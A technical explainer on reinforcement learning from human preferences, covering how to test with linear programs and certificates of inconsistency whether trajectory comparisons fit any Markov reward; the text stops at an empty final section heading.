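# Testing whether noisy trajectory comparisons are consistent with a Markov reward function

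## Trajectories, comparisons and Markov rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. In chess, the rules determine what earns a reward, but nobody has a good formula for a robot that folds clothes. For tasks like this, researchers often show a person (the labeler) two recordings of behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such answers.

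The usual fit assumes a *Markov reward*, meaning that the value of a stretch of behavior is the sum of a score for each step, and each score depends only on the agent's situation and action at that step. People do not always judge this way, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some preferences fit no Markov reward. Anyone with a set of comparisons may therefore want to check whether they are compatible with the assumption before training anything on the fitted reward.

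### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does there. After each action the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. If the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, the transitions are Markov, and the environment together with a Markov reward forms a *Markov decision process*. A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of states and actions,

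$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

Many papers say "segment" when the trajectory is a short clip from a longer run.

A *reward* is a number for a single step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the third step's reward is multiplied by 0.81, and with $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. A reward and a discount factor together rank all trajectories that begin in the same state. A driving example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a safe drive a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0 and a crash −50, so the reward ranks them in that order.

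The formula above already has a Markov reward in it, since $r$ takes only the current state and action as inputs. (Abel and colleagues also allow it to depend on the next state; nothing important changes.) A *history-dependent reward* takes something more. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return as

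$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}),$$

where $h$ is a running summary of the trajectory so far, and a fixed rule updates it at every step from the old summary, the state and the action. In one of their tasks an agent has to enter one zone to collect a key before a second zone, the treasure, pays anything. The state holds only the agent's position. Standing on the treasure is therefore worth something or nothing depending on where the agent has been, and the position alone does not settle which. The summary $h$ may stand for a feature of the world that the labeler notices and the state omits, like the key. It may also stand for something in the labeler's head, such as a mood that an early blunder has soured.

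Whether a reward is Markov thus depends on what counts as the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the reward in its Atari experiments a function of the four preceding observations. That reward is Markov if the state consists of four frames, but history-dependent if it consists of a single frame.

A *trajectory utility* is a single number assigned to a whole trajectory, without assuming that it is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Every return is a trajectory utility, but many trajectory utilities are not the return of any Markov reward. The fitting procedure in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) keeps the two separate. It first estimates one free number per trajectory from the comparisons, and makes the Markov assumption only afterwards, when it splits those numbers into rewards for individual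 steps.

### From comparisons to a fitted reward

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues is still fairly typical of how comparisons are collected. A labeler watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, rated them equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, for a total of half an hour to five hours of human time.

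Bewley and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people find comparisons easier than absolute ratings, such as marks out of ten, and vary less in making them, partly because they don't have to keep an absolute scale steady in memory. Comparisons are still noisy. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from a pool of 100 annotators and describes people who disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answer to the same pair.

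A fit therefore needs a *choice model*, a rule that turns a difference in utility into the probability of each answer. Almost everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{G(\tau^1)}}{e^{G(\tau^1)} + e^{G(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau^1) - G(\tau^2))}}.$$

Here $\tau^1 \succ \tau^2$ means that the labeler picks the first trajectory. If the two returns are equal, the labeler is equally likely to pick either trajectory. The labeler picks the trajectory with the higher return 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The S-shaped curve that maps the difference in returns to these probabilities is the *link function*.

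The details of the formula vary between papers. Bewley and colleagues divide the lead by a "temperature", and a high temperature brings every answer closer to a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues leave out discounting, which assumes that the labeler does not care when things happen in the clip. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses discounted returns in the same formula. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. They add this because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better, whereas the formula alone predicts an error rate that falls to zero as the lead grows.

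Researchers fit the reward by searching, usually over the weights of a neural network, for the $r$ that minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*. For clear-cut answers, this loss is the sum over all comparisons of the negative log probability that the model gives to the labeler's answer. The result is the reward under which the answers were most likely. It is never unique, since adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no probability for trajectories of equal length.

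*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the common offline version. The fitted reward then scores a much larger collection of recorded behavior that no labeler has judged, and an agent trains on those scores.

### Containers and lids

The running example is a robot that passes through two rooms. In room one it picks a red or a blue container, and in room two it picks a red or a blue lid. That gives four trajectories, RR, RB, BR and BB, with the container's color first. The labeler likes the colors to match, and so prefers RR to RB and BB to BR. The state in room two records only that the robot is in room two, not which container it is carrying.

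A Markov reward in this environment consists of four scores, one for each of the two containers and two lids. RR and RB both have the red container, which adds the same amount to each total, so preferring RR to RB requires the red lid to score higher than the blue one. Likewise, BB and BR both have the blue container, so preferring BB to BR requires the blue lid to score higher than the red one. No Markov reward can meet both requirements. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both lid scores by the same factor.

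A history-dependent reward can handle this case by assigning 1 to a lid that matches the container and 0 otherwise. The same rule becomes a Markov reward if the state in room two also records the container's color.

The usual fit does not reveal the problem. Suppose the data contain 70 answers that prefer RR to RB and 30 that prefer BB to BR. With no discounting, the best Markov reward puts the red lid ahead of the blue one by ln(70/30), about 0.85, which predicts that a labeler will favor the red lid 70% of the time on any container. A robot trained on this reward puts red lids on everything. The error stays hidden as long as the robot also picks red containers. If it is given a blue container, it adds a red lid, which the labeler rejected in all 30 comparisons with blue containers.

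Abel and colleagues give a similar case, a two-state, two-action task in which the agent should take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states are positions. This sounds like an ordinary instruction, which suggests that the difficulty also arises outside contrived puzzles.

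### The question and its neighbors

The question is whether some Markov reward on a fixed state description could have produced a given finite set of noisy comparisons.

Without noise, a reward function produces a set of preferences if the labeler prefers one trajectory to another whenever the first has the higher summed reward, which is the definition Christiano and colleagues use. With noise, the Bradley-Terry formula never gives any answer a probability of zero, so every reward function could have produced every data set. Even a reward of zero everywhere could have done so, because it makes each answer a coin flip. A sensible test is therefore whether the answers would be too surprising under every Markov reward.

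In the example, the chance of RR beating RB and the chance of BB beating BR must add up to 1 under any Markov reward, since the first depends on the red lid's lead over the blue lid and the second on the blue lid's lead over the red. A single answer to each question is weak evidence, because even if both answers favor the matching colors (RR and BB), the best-fitting Markov reward gives that result a probability of one quarter. With fifty independent answers to each question, the expected number favoring matching colors is 50 out of 100 under any Markov reward. If 90 do, noise of this kind is no longer a believable explanation.

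Testing whether any Markov reward is consistent with the comparisons is different from finding the one that fits best. A fitting procedure always returns a reward, even when none fits, as the red-lid robot example shows. Evaluating a single candidate doesn't settle the question either. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a rank correlation between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a proposed reward and discount factor agree with a person's rankings. A low score counts against that candidate, but another Markov reward might do better.

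Whether the environment's transitions are Markov is a separate question from whether the reward is. In the container example the transitions are Markov, since room two follows room one whatever the robot picks up, yet no Markov reward fits the labeler's preferences. Early and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition, where the dynamics are Markov and only the reward depends on history. Conversely, if a door jams on every third use and the state doesn't include the number of uses, the transitions are not Markov, but a labeler who cares only about how many steps the robot spends in room two still has a Markov reward.

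### What a mistake costs

Wrongly assuming a Markov reward trains the wrong behavior, and the damage can extend beyond the trajectories that labelers saw. A Markov reward gives a step the same value wherever it occurs, and training can combine steps in new ways. In a toy problem from Tu and colleagues, the estimated reward for one step is 3 when the true reward is 2. The agent then uses that step in a trajectory that nobody had judged, and chooses that trajectory over the best one available. The error in this example comes from having too few labels. An error that comes from the form of the reward affects unjudged trajectories in the same way, but more labels of the same kind will not remove it.

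Markov rewards have failed in reported experiments on tasks where history matters. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used 300 comparisons to train a simulated one-legged hopper to do a double backflip, which requires a reward that reflects how many rotations have already happened. The agent learned the task with a history-dependent reward but not with a Markov reward. On the key-and-treasure task, which the researchers designed to depend on history, Early and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 7.76 in the Markov model's predicted returns, against 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. The models learned from synthetic returns rather than human comparisons, so the result shows the size of the error when history is known to matter, but not how often history matters to people.

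The opposite mistake, allowing the reward to depend on history when it is actually Markov, requires more data. Abel and colleagues warn that history-based rewards suffer from a "curse of dimensionality in the length of the history". With ten state-action pairs, a Markov reward is ten numbers, while a reward that may depend on everything so far can need 100,000 numbers for the fifth step alone. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives one success-or-failure label per trajectory. Partly because the paper does not assume a Markov reward, its guarantee on how much the agent loses while learning is weaker than the standard one by extra factors in the trajectory's length and the number of states.

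In a Markov decision process, an agent that looks only at the current state can do as well as one that remembers everything, a standard result that *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) restates. If the reward depends on history, the agent may need memory to do as well. For example, a robot that wants to match lids to containers has to remember, in room two, which container it holds.

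In practice the extra flexibility sometimes doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues trained a Markov reward and a transformer, which takes in the whole sequence, on the same labels. On a large maze the agent with the Markov reward scored 6.4 and the agent with the transformer 36.8. On closing a window, a fixed routine on which annotators hardly disagreed, the Markov reward had 75.4% success and the transformer 74.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues saw a clearer loss on one robot-arm task with a can, where a recurrent network with memory led to 30.5% success and a Markov reward to 47.5%. Their own transformer reached 50.5% from the same labels, so the choice of network matters as well as the memory. A gap in scores between two trained agents is therefore weak evidence about whether the comparisons are consistent with a Markov reward.

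## The linear-programming test for noise-free comparisons

The contradiction between the matching labeler's two preferences is easy to see. But among several hundred comparisons of longer trajectories, a contradiction can involve dozens of answers, and nobody would spot it by reading them. It can be detected with a *linear program*, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, sometimes while maximizing another linear quantity. Standard software either returns such numbers or reports that none exist. The test assumes every answer is correct, and a single mistake by the labeler can make it fail, so it is only a starting point for real labels.

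### Count vectors and difference vectors

Fix a discount factor $\gamma$ and list the state-action pairs that occur in the data. The *count vector* of a trajectory has one entry for each pair, which records how often the pair occurs, except that an occurrence at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t$ instead of 1:

$$c(\tau)[s,a] = \sum_{t\,:\,(s_t, a_t) = (s,a)} \gamma^t.$$

The unknown reward is a vector $R$ with one entry for each pair, in the same order as the counts. The return of the trajectory is the dot product $c(\tau)\cdot R$, which is the sum of each count times the reward of its pair. This is the usual return with its terms grouped by pair, so two trajectories with the same count vector have the same return under every Markov reward. The count vectors in the container example are as follows.

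| Trajectory | Red container | Blue container | Red lid | Blue lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| RB | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\gamma$ |
| BR | 0 | 1 | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ |

The *difference vector* of a comparison is the winner's count vector minus the loser's, $d = c(\tau^{\text{win}}) - c(\tau^{\text{lose}})$. In a tie, either trajectory can take the winner's place. A reward $R$ agrees with a strict preference exactly when $d \cdot R > 0$, and with a tie exactly when $d \cdot R = 0$. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe this geometrically: each strict preference restricts the possible rewards to one side of a plane through the origin. Only the direction of $R$ matters, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no ranking.

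Shi and Knox describe a trajectory by a few features, such as a trip's duration and cost, instead of its state-action pairs. This helps when there are too many distinct states to count, but a failed test then rules out only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the vectors need one entry for each combination of state, action and next state.

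### The margin and the bound

The test looks for a vector $R$ such that

$$d_i \cdot R \ge 1 \ \text{ for every strict preference } i, \qquad d_j \cdot R = 0 \ \text{ for every tie } j.$$

The right-hand side is 1 because linear programs can't express strict inequalities such as $d_i\cdot R > 0$. If the constraints were $d_i\cdot R \ge 0$, every set of comparisons would pass the test, since $R = 0$ satisfies them all. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem when they infer a reward from an expert's behavior, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal, including the expert's.

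Ruling out only $R=0$ doesn't solve this. A reward of 1 for the red container and 0 for everything else also satisfies both of the matching labeler's weak inequalities, because it scores RR and RB equally and BB and BR equally. Komanduru and Honorio have a separate category for cases in which non-zero rewards satisfy all the weak inequalities but none satisfies all the strict ones.

Requiring a lead of at least 1 excludes these rewards but keeps a rescaled version of every reward that fits the answers. Suppose some $R$ fits them, giving every preferred trajectory a strictly higher return. There are finitely many comparisons, so there is a smallest lead, say 0.02. Multiplying $R$ by 50 raises that lead to 1 and the others to at least 1, while the differences between tied trajectories stay at zero. The program therefore has a solution exactly when some Markov reward with this discount factor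 fits all the answers. It doesn't need a quantity to maximize. Skaf (2005), in example code for the textbook *Convex Optimization*, separates two sets of points with a program of this kind, whose objective is to minimize the number 0.

A second version replaces the 1 with an unknown margin $\varepsilon$ and maximizes $\varepsilon$. It must also bound $R$, because otherwise scaling up any reward with a positive margin would increase the margin without limit. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep every weight between −1 and 1 in a similar program for rating the answers of language models. Vandenberghe and Skaf (2005) instead limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector to 1, which works equally well but is no longer a linear program. Abel and colleagues' algorithm for sets of policies maximizes a margin without stating any bound.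 As printed, it has no maximum in exactly the cases where a suitable reward exists, so an implementation needs to add a bound.

A linear program that combines a fixed margin with a bound on rewards can reject consistent data. Suppose a labeler prefers a red lid to a blue one, and let $\gamma = 0.4$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the red lid can lead by at most 2, which discounting reduces to 0.8. A program that requires a lead of 1 therefore fails, even though a reward that fits the preference is easy to find. Nasipuri and colleagues prove more generally that when a linear reward fits the preferences, their program can meet its margin without adjusting individual scores only if that margin does not exceed the largest one attainable within the bound. The safe choices are a fixed margin with no bound, or a bound with a margin that can shrink.

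### Two labelers, worked by hand

Write $C_r$ and $C_b$ for the rewards of the red and blue containers, and $L_r$ and $L_b$ for those of the lids. The first labeler likes red throughout. This person prefers RR to RB, BR to BB and RR to BR, and rates RB and BR equally good. The first two answers have the same difference vector, $(0, 0, \gamma, -\gamma)$, so the program contains three distinct conditions:

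$$\gamma(L_r - L_b) \ge 1, \qquad C_r - C_b \ge 1, \qquad (C_r - C_b) - \gamma(L_r - L_b) = 0.$$

One solution is $C_r = 1$, $L_r = 1/\gamma$, and zero for both blue items. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the red lid's reward is about 1.11, which offsets its arriving one step later. The labeler's answers are consistent with infinitely many Markov rewards.

The matching labeler prefers RR to RB and BB to BR. The difference vectors are $(0,0,\gamma,-\gamma)$ and $(0,0,-\gamma,\gamma)$, which gives

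$$\gamma(L_r - L_b) \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\gamma(L_r - L_b) \ge 1.$$

The same number would have to be at least 1 and at most −1, so the program has no solution. The two difference vectors also add up to zero, which alone proves the inconsistency. In the second version of the program, the largest margin is 0, which the solver reaches by giving the two lids equal rewards. A zero margin means that no Markov reward fits, even though the solver still returns a reward, so anyone running this version needs to check the margin.

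### What Abel and colleagues proved

Abel and colleagues came to this program by considering a designer who wants a reward that conveys a particular task. They consider three ways to state the task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in each state. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories that start in the same state and have the same length, which is the closest of the three to a set of comparisons. For each of the three, they prove that some tasks fit no Markov reward.

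Their example for trajectories has two states, visited one after the other, and two actions. The good trajectories use a different action in each state, and the bad ones repeat an action. This is the XOR pattern ("one or the other but not both"). Apart from the names, it is the container example with a labeler who likes the colors to differ, and no Markov reward fits it for the same reason.

They also prove that, for all three kinds of task, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trajectories are the easiest case. The program has one unknown for each state-action pair and one condition for each comparison, however long the trajectories are. It doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so comparisons collected in several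 environments can go into one program if the states and actions mean the same thing in all of them. Policies are harder because the program needs the expected discounted count of each state-action pair, which depends on the transitions. There can also be a great many policies to rank, since even four states and three actions allow 81.

The appendix lemma for trajectories has the right idea but a faulty inequality. It requires the difference between two returns to be *at most* a non-negative quantity $\varepsilon$, which the program then maximizes. Taken literally, every reward passes, since $\varepsilon$ can grow until the condition holds. The lemma also gives $R$ as many entries as the trajectory has steps. The correct condition, when the labeler prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$, is

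$$\big(c(\tau_i) - c(\tau_j)\big)\cdot R \ \ge\ \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon > 0,$$

with one entry of $R$ for each state-action pair. The theorem survives the slip, and the algorithm printed for policies has its inequality the right way round.

The test's speed depends on allowing rewards to be any real number. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof covers orderings of policies, with rewards that depend on the next state, and encodes logic puzzles as reward problems.

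The encoding carries over to undiscounted trajectories. If every reward must be 0 or 1, preferring one step to another fixes the first at 1 and the second at 0. If a labeler prefers a trajectory with steps *x*, *y* and *z* to one that repeats the zero step three times, at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* must be worth 1, which is a logical "or". Two more comparisons can force exactly one of two steps to be worth 1, which is a logical "not". None of this slows down a test for *some* Markov reward, but it matters when testing whether a success-or-failure signal at each step could explain the data.

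Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. They used small environments, by default with four states, three actions, randomly chosen transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran their program on each. In nearly every setting, some sets fit no Markov reward. The share that did fit fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

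These shares don't carry over to comparisons of trajectories. The sets were randomly generated, and the main version of the test requires all acceptable policies to tie for first place. More sets passed when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others. Trajectory comparisons require ties only where the labeler reports them. A set of policies can also fail because two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, as in an example from Abel and colleagues that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses. No reward can make one of these policies better than the other, but they produce identical trajectories, so a labeler has nothing to compare.

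Later papers give exact conditions for policies. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if each state has a list of allowed actions and the set consists of every policy that keeps to those lists. The grid task of always moving in the same direction fails because its lists would have to include all four directions, which would also allow policies that turn. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to favor the acceptable policies over all others.

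### When the discount factor is unknown

Everything so far took $\gamma$ as given. Abel and colleagues count it as part of the environment, whereas Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, count it as part of the objective. Neither convention determines how much a particular labeler discounts the later part of a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) recommends using the labeler's own discount factor when fitting a reward, but calls its advice speculative and notes that no one has studied the question rigorously.

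Assuming the wrong value can make a Markov labeler look inconsistent. Suppose a robot stays in one state and at each of three steps either folds a towel (F) or waits (W). The labeler prefers FWW to WWW, and also prefers FWW to WFF, perhaps out of impatience. If $x$ is the reward for folding minus the reward for waiting, the program requires

$$x \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 - \gamma - \gamma^2)\,x \ge 1.$$

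With $\gamma = 0.5$, $x = 4$ satisfies both conditions. With $\gamma = 1$, the second condition becomes $-x \ge 1$, and the linear program has no solution. A failure at one discount factor therefore rules out only Markov rewards with that discount factor.

If both $\gamma$ and $R$ are unknown, the conditions are no longer linear, because they multiply powers of $\gamma$ by entries of $R$. The usual remedy is to choose a grid of discount factors, solve one linear program at each, and stop at the first success. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2025) does this to test whether households' grocery purchases fit a standard economic model of discounting. A success at any grid value shows that the comparisons are consistent with a Markov reward, because the solver has found one that fits. If every value fails, a discount factor between two of them might still work.

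In the towel example, suppose the labeler rates FWW and WFF equally good and prefers FWW to WWW. Then $(1-\gamma-\gamma^2)\,x$ must be zero while $x$ is at least 1, which requires $\gamma = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618. This is irrational, so a grid of $\gamma$ values in steps of 0.01, or of any other decimal fraction, misses it.

Gauthier's results suggest that narrow ranges also occur in real data. Across 494 households, the range of discount factors that fit was 0.005 wide on average and never wider than 0.013. A grid with steps of 0.01 would miss a range of average width about half the time, so Gauthier's grid of 0.001 was better suited to measuring them. The ranges are narrow partly because of Gauthier's method. No household fit the model exactly, so Gauthier loosened the conditions for each one only until some discount factor fit, and few discount factors fit at that point.

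*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) uses a much coarser grid of discount factors, from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and does not reject the same kind of model for people living alone. The coarse grid does not weaken that result, because leaving out discount factors can only make the model harder to fit.

When all the preferences are strict, the grid spacing limits the margin by which a reward that the sweep missed can satisfy them. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the trajectories have $T$ steps. Changing the discount factor by $\delta$ then changes any difference in returns by at most $T(T-1)\delta$. At a grid value where the program fails, the best margin is zero, so at a distance $\delta$ from it the best margin is at most $T(T-1)\delta$. With three steps and a grid spacing of 0.01, every skipped value is within 0.005 of the grid, so the margin there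 is at most 0.03. Any reward that the sweep missed therefore makes at least one of the labeler's strict preferences almost a tie. The bound grows roughly with the square of the trajectory length, and it doesn't cover reported ties, which have to hold exactly.

Several labelers may share a reward but discount differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for experts whose behavior is observed. Once every expert's discount factor is fixed, the search for a reward is again a linear program. But a grid search needs one dimension per expert, so ten experts with 100 values each would require solving $100^{10}$ programs. The paper instead uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next values to try based on the results so far. This requires solving far fewer programs but, like a grid search, can miss a small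 region where a reward exists.

The matching labeler needs no sweep over $\gamma$ because its comparisons are inconsistent at every discount factor. Any positive $\gamma$ scales both lid rewards equally, so the two conditions still contradict each other. At $\gamma = 0$ the lid rewards have zero weight, so both difference vectors are zero and the program's constraints become $0 \ge 1$. Abel and colleagues note that their XOR example also fails at every discount factor. The labeler's comparisons remain inconsistent under hyperbolic discounting, a popular model of human impatience that weights step $t$ by $1/(1+kt)$, for some positive $k$, instead of $\gamma^t$.

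## What makes a finite set of comparisons inconsistent

Whenever the linear program fails, some of the comparisons contradict one another. Their difference vectors add up to zero, although some may have to be counted more than once, and this rules out every Markov reward. The matching labeler's two difference vectors, for example, add up to zero when each is counted once. The pattern of the contradiction also determines whether a history-dependent reward could fit the answers, because some sets of answers fit no reward of any kind.

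### Either a reward or a certificate

Suppose that a labeler gives $n$ strict preferences, with difference vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$. The mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that exactly one of two things is true:

1. Some reward $R$ satisfies $d_i \cdot R > 0$ for every $i$.
2. Some weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$, none of them negative and not all zero, satisfy $\sum_i p_i d_i = 0$.

Weights of this kind are called a *certificate of inconsistency*, and a result with this either-or form is called a *theorem of the alternative*. *Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) collects Gordan's theorem and many related theorems.

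It is easy to prove that the two can't both hold. If they did, then

$$0 = \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big) \cdot R = \sum_i p_i\,(d_i \cdot R) > 0.$$

The first equality holds because the weighted vectors sum to zero, and the last inequality holds because every $d_i \cdot R$ is positive and at least one weight is positive. A certificate therefore rules out every Markov reward with the discount factor used to compute the count vectors.

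It is harder to show that one of the two always holds. Treating each difference vector as a point, the weighted averages of these points form a region. In two dimensions, this is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. If the region contains the origin, the weights that produce this average are a certificate. If it doesn't, let $R$ be the point of the region closest to the origin. Read as a list of rewards, $R$ fits every answer. If some $d_i \cdot R$ were zero or negative, a small step from $R$ towards $d_i$ would stay inside the region and end up closer to the origin, contradicting the choice of $R$.

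Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, proves the same thing without geometry, by eliminating the unknown rewards one at a time. To eliminate an unknown, Ball combines each inequality that bounds it from below with each one that bounds it from above, so that the unknown cancels. Each new inequality is a weighted sum of the original ones. If the last step leaves a false statement about plain numbers, the weights that led to it are a certificate. The matching labeler's conditions, $\gamma(L_r - L_b) \ge 1$ and $-\gamma(L_r - L_b) \ge 1$, need only one step, because adding them with weights 1 and 1 gives $0 \ge 2$. The number of inequalities can grow quickly, so practical software uses other methods.

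### Reading a certificate and getting one from a solver

In the container example, the weights 1 and 1 count each comparison once. The two winners, RR and BB, together contain one red container, one blue container, one red lid and one blue lid, and so do the two losers, RB and BR. A Markov reward therefore gives the winners the same total return as the losers, but the labeler's answers imply that the winners' total is higher. The XOR example from Abel and colleagues has the same certificate.

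A solver can produce the weights as a by-product. When the program maximizes a margin, the solver also computes a dual value for each comparison, which measures how much the best margin would improve if that comparison's condition were slightly looser. For strict preferences, the dual values are never negative and add up to 1. When the best margin is zero, they form a certificate. The matching labeler's two answers get 1/2 each, which is equivalent to 1 and 1 because only the proportions matter. When the program uses a fixed margin, many solvers return a certificate on request if they find no solution, often called a "Farkas certificate" or "dual ray". A second linear program can also search for the weights directly.

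Anyone can check the solver's answer by adding up the weighted vectors. Rounding errors can make this check unreliable, but if the discount factor is a rational number such as 9/10, a theorem in Border's notes guarantees a certificate with whole-number weights, which can be checked exactly. Whenever the comparisons are inconsistent, there is also a certificate that uses at most one more comparison than there are state-action pairs. With ten pairs, for example, eleven comparisons are enough to prove that a data set of thousands is inconsistent.

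The weight on a tie may be negative, because a tie requires $d_j \cdot R = 0$, which still holds after multiplication by any number. At least one strict preference must still have a positive weight, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies any set of ties. Border credits this version of the rule to Theodore Motzkin. For example, suppose a labeler prefers RR to RB but rates BR and BB equally good. Treating BR as the winner of the tie makes both difference vectors $(0, 0, \gamma, -\gamma)$, and they cancel with weights 1 and −1. The two answers are inconsistent because the first requires the red lid to score higher than the blue one, while the tie requires them to score the same.

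### Cancellation conditions

Researchers met this problem decades earlier in the study of probability judgments. Suppose a person says which of two events is more likely, for many pairs of events. The problem is to determine whether any probabilities agree with all the answers. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, much as a return is the sum of the rewards for its steps. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proposed that adding the same new outcomes to both events should not change which is more likely, and he asked whether a complete ranking that obeys this rule always agrees with some probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it does not always do so. Conder and Slinko (2004) reproduce their counterexample in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*.

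The counterexample carries over to trajectories. Suppose a robot passes through five rooms in a fixed order and either cleans or skips each one. A labeler gives four answers:

| The winner cleans rooms | The loser cleans rooms |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | only 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 |

Each column contains rooms 1 and 3 once and rooms 2, 4 and 5 twice. The skipped rooms balance as well, so weights of 1 on all four comparisons form a certificate. If the labeler withdraws any one of the four answers, some Markov reward fits the other three.

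A *cancellation condition* forbids contradictions of this sort. It applies to any list of strict preferences, with repeats allowed. If the winners and losers on the list contain the same steps in total, after discounting, then no labeler with a Markov reward can hold all the preferences. Repeating a preference three times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 3, so a violation is a certificate with whole-number weights.

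Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg stated their conditions for probabilities. Scott's *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964) gave the version that later authors mostly use. As Ibeling, Icard and colleagues present it in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Scott's lemma covers any finite set of vectors with rational entries, which includes count vectors whenever the discount factor is rational. The lemma assumes a complete ranking, but comparison data almost never contain every pair. Fishburn's *Additive measurement* makes a small change to the condition for partial data, so that it forbids only balanced lists in which every preference is strict.

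Abel and colleagues suspected that axioms could precisely characterize the tasks that no Markov reward can express, but left this for future work. For strict orderings of trajectories with a fractional discount factor, the cancellation conditions already do so.

### Why no short list of conditions is enough

A plain ranking is much easier to check. Suppes (1972), in *Measurement*, points out that when a person has compared every pair in a finite set, three axioms guarantee that some numbers reproduce the ranking, and the axioms can be checked on at most three objects at a time. A similar list of axioms for Markov rewards, if one exists, might involve six or eight trajectories at a time.

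No such list exists for the measurement problems closest to this one. *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) proves this for judgments of difference, such as whether one pair of tones is closer in pitch than another. Ibeling and colleagues prove it for judgments of probability, using a construction by Fishburn. For any number of outcomes $m \geq 6$, Fishburn found a ranking that violates a cancellation condition with $m-1$ distinct comparisons but none with fewer. In the cleaning example, a list that stops at conditions with 20 comparisons would miss a contradiction among 21 comparisons in a house with 22 rooms, and any longer list would miss one in a larger house.

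Short conditions still detect most failures in small cases. Conder and Slinko listed by computer all the tie-free rankings that satisfy de Finetti's rule, treating rankings that differ only in how the outcomes are numbered as the same. With five outcomes there are 546, of which 30 fit no probabilities. With six there are 169,444, of which 45,257 fit none. Four comparisons are enough to show the inconsistency in 44,987 of these, and the other 270 need five. With seven outcomes, some rankings need seven comparisons. These counts weight every ranking equally, so they don't predict how often people's answers would fail, but they do show that inconsistency is not rare among rankings that pass the simpler test. The linear program covers all the conditions at once, so the lack of a short list is not an obstacle in practice.

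### Three kinds of violation

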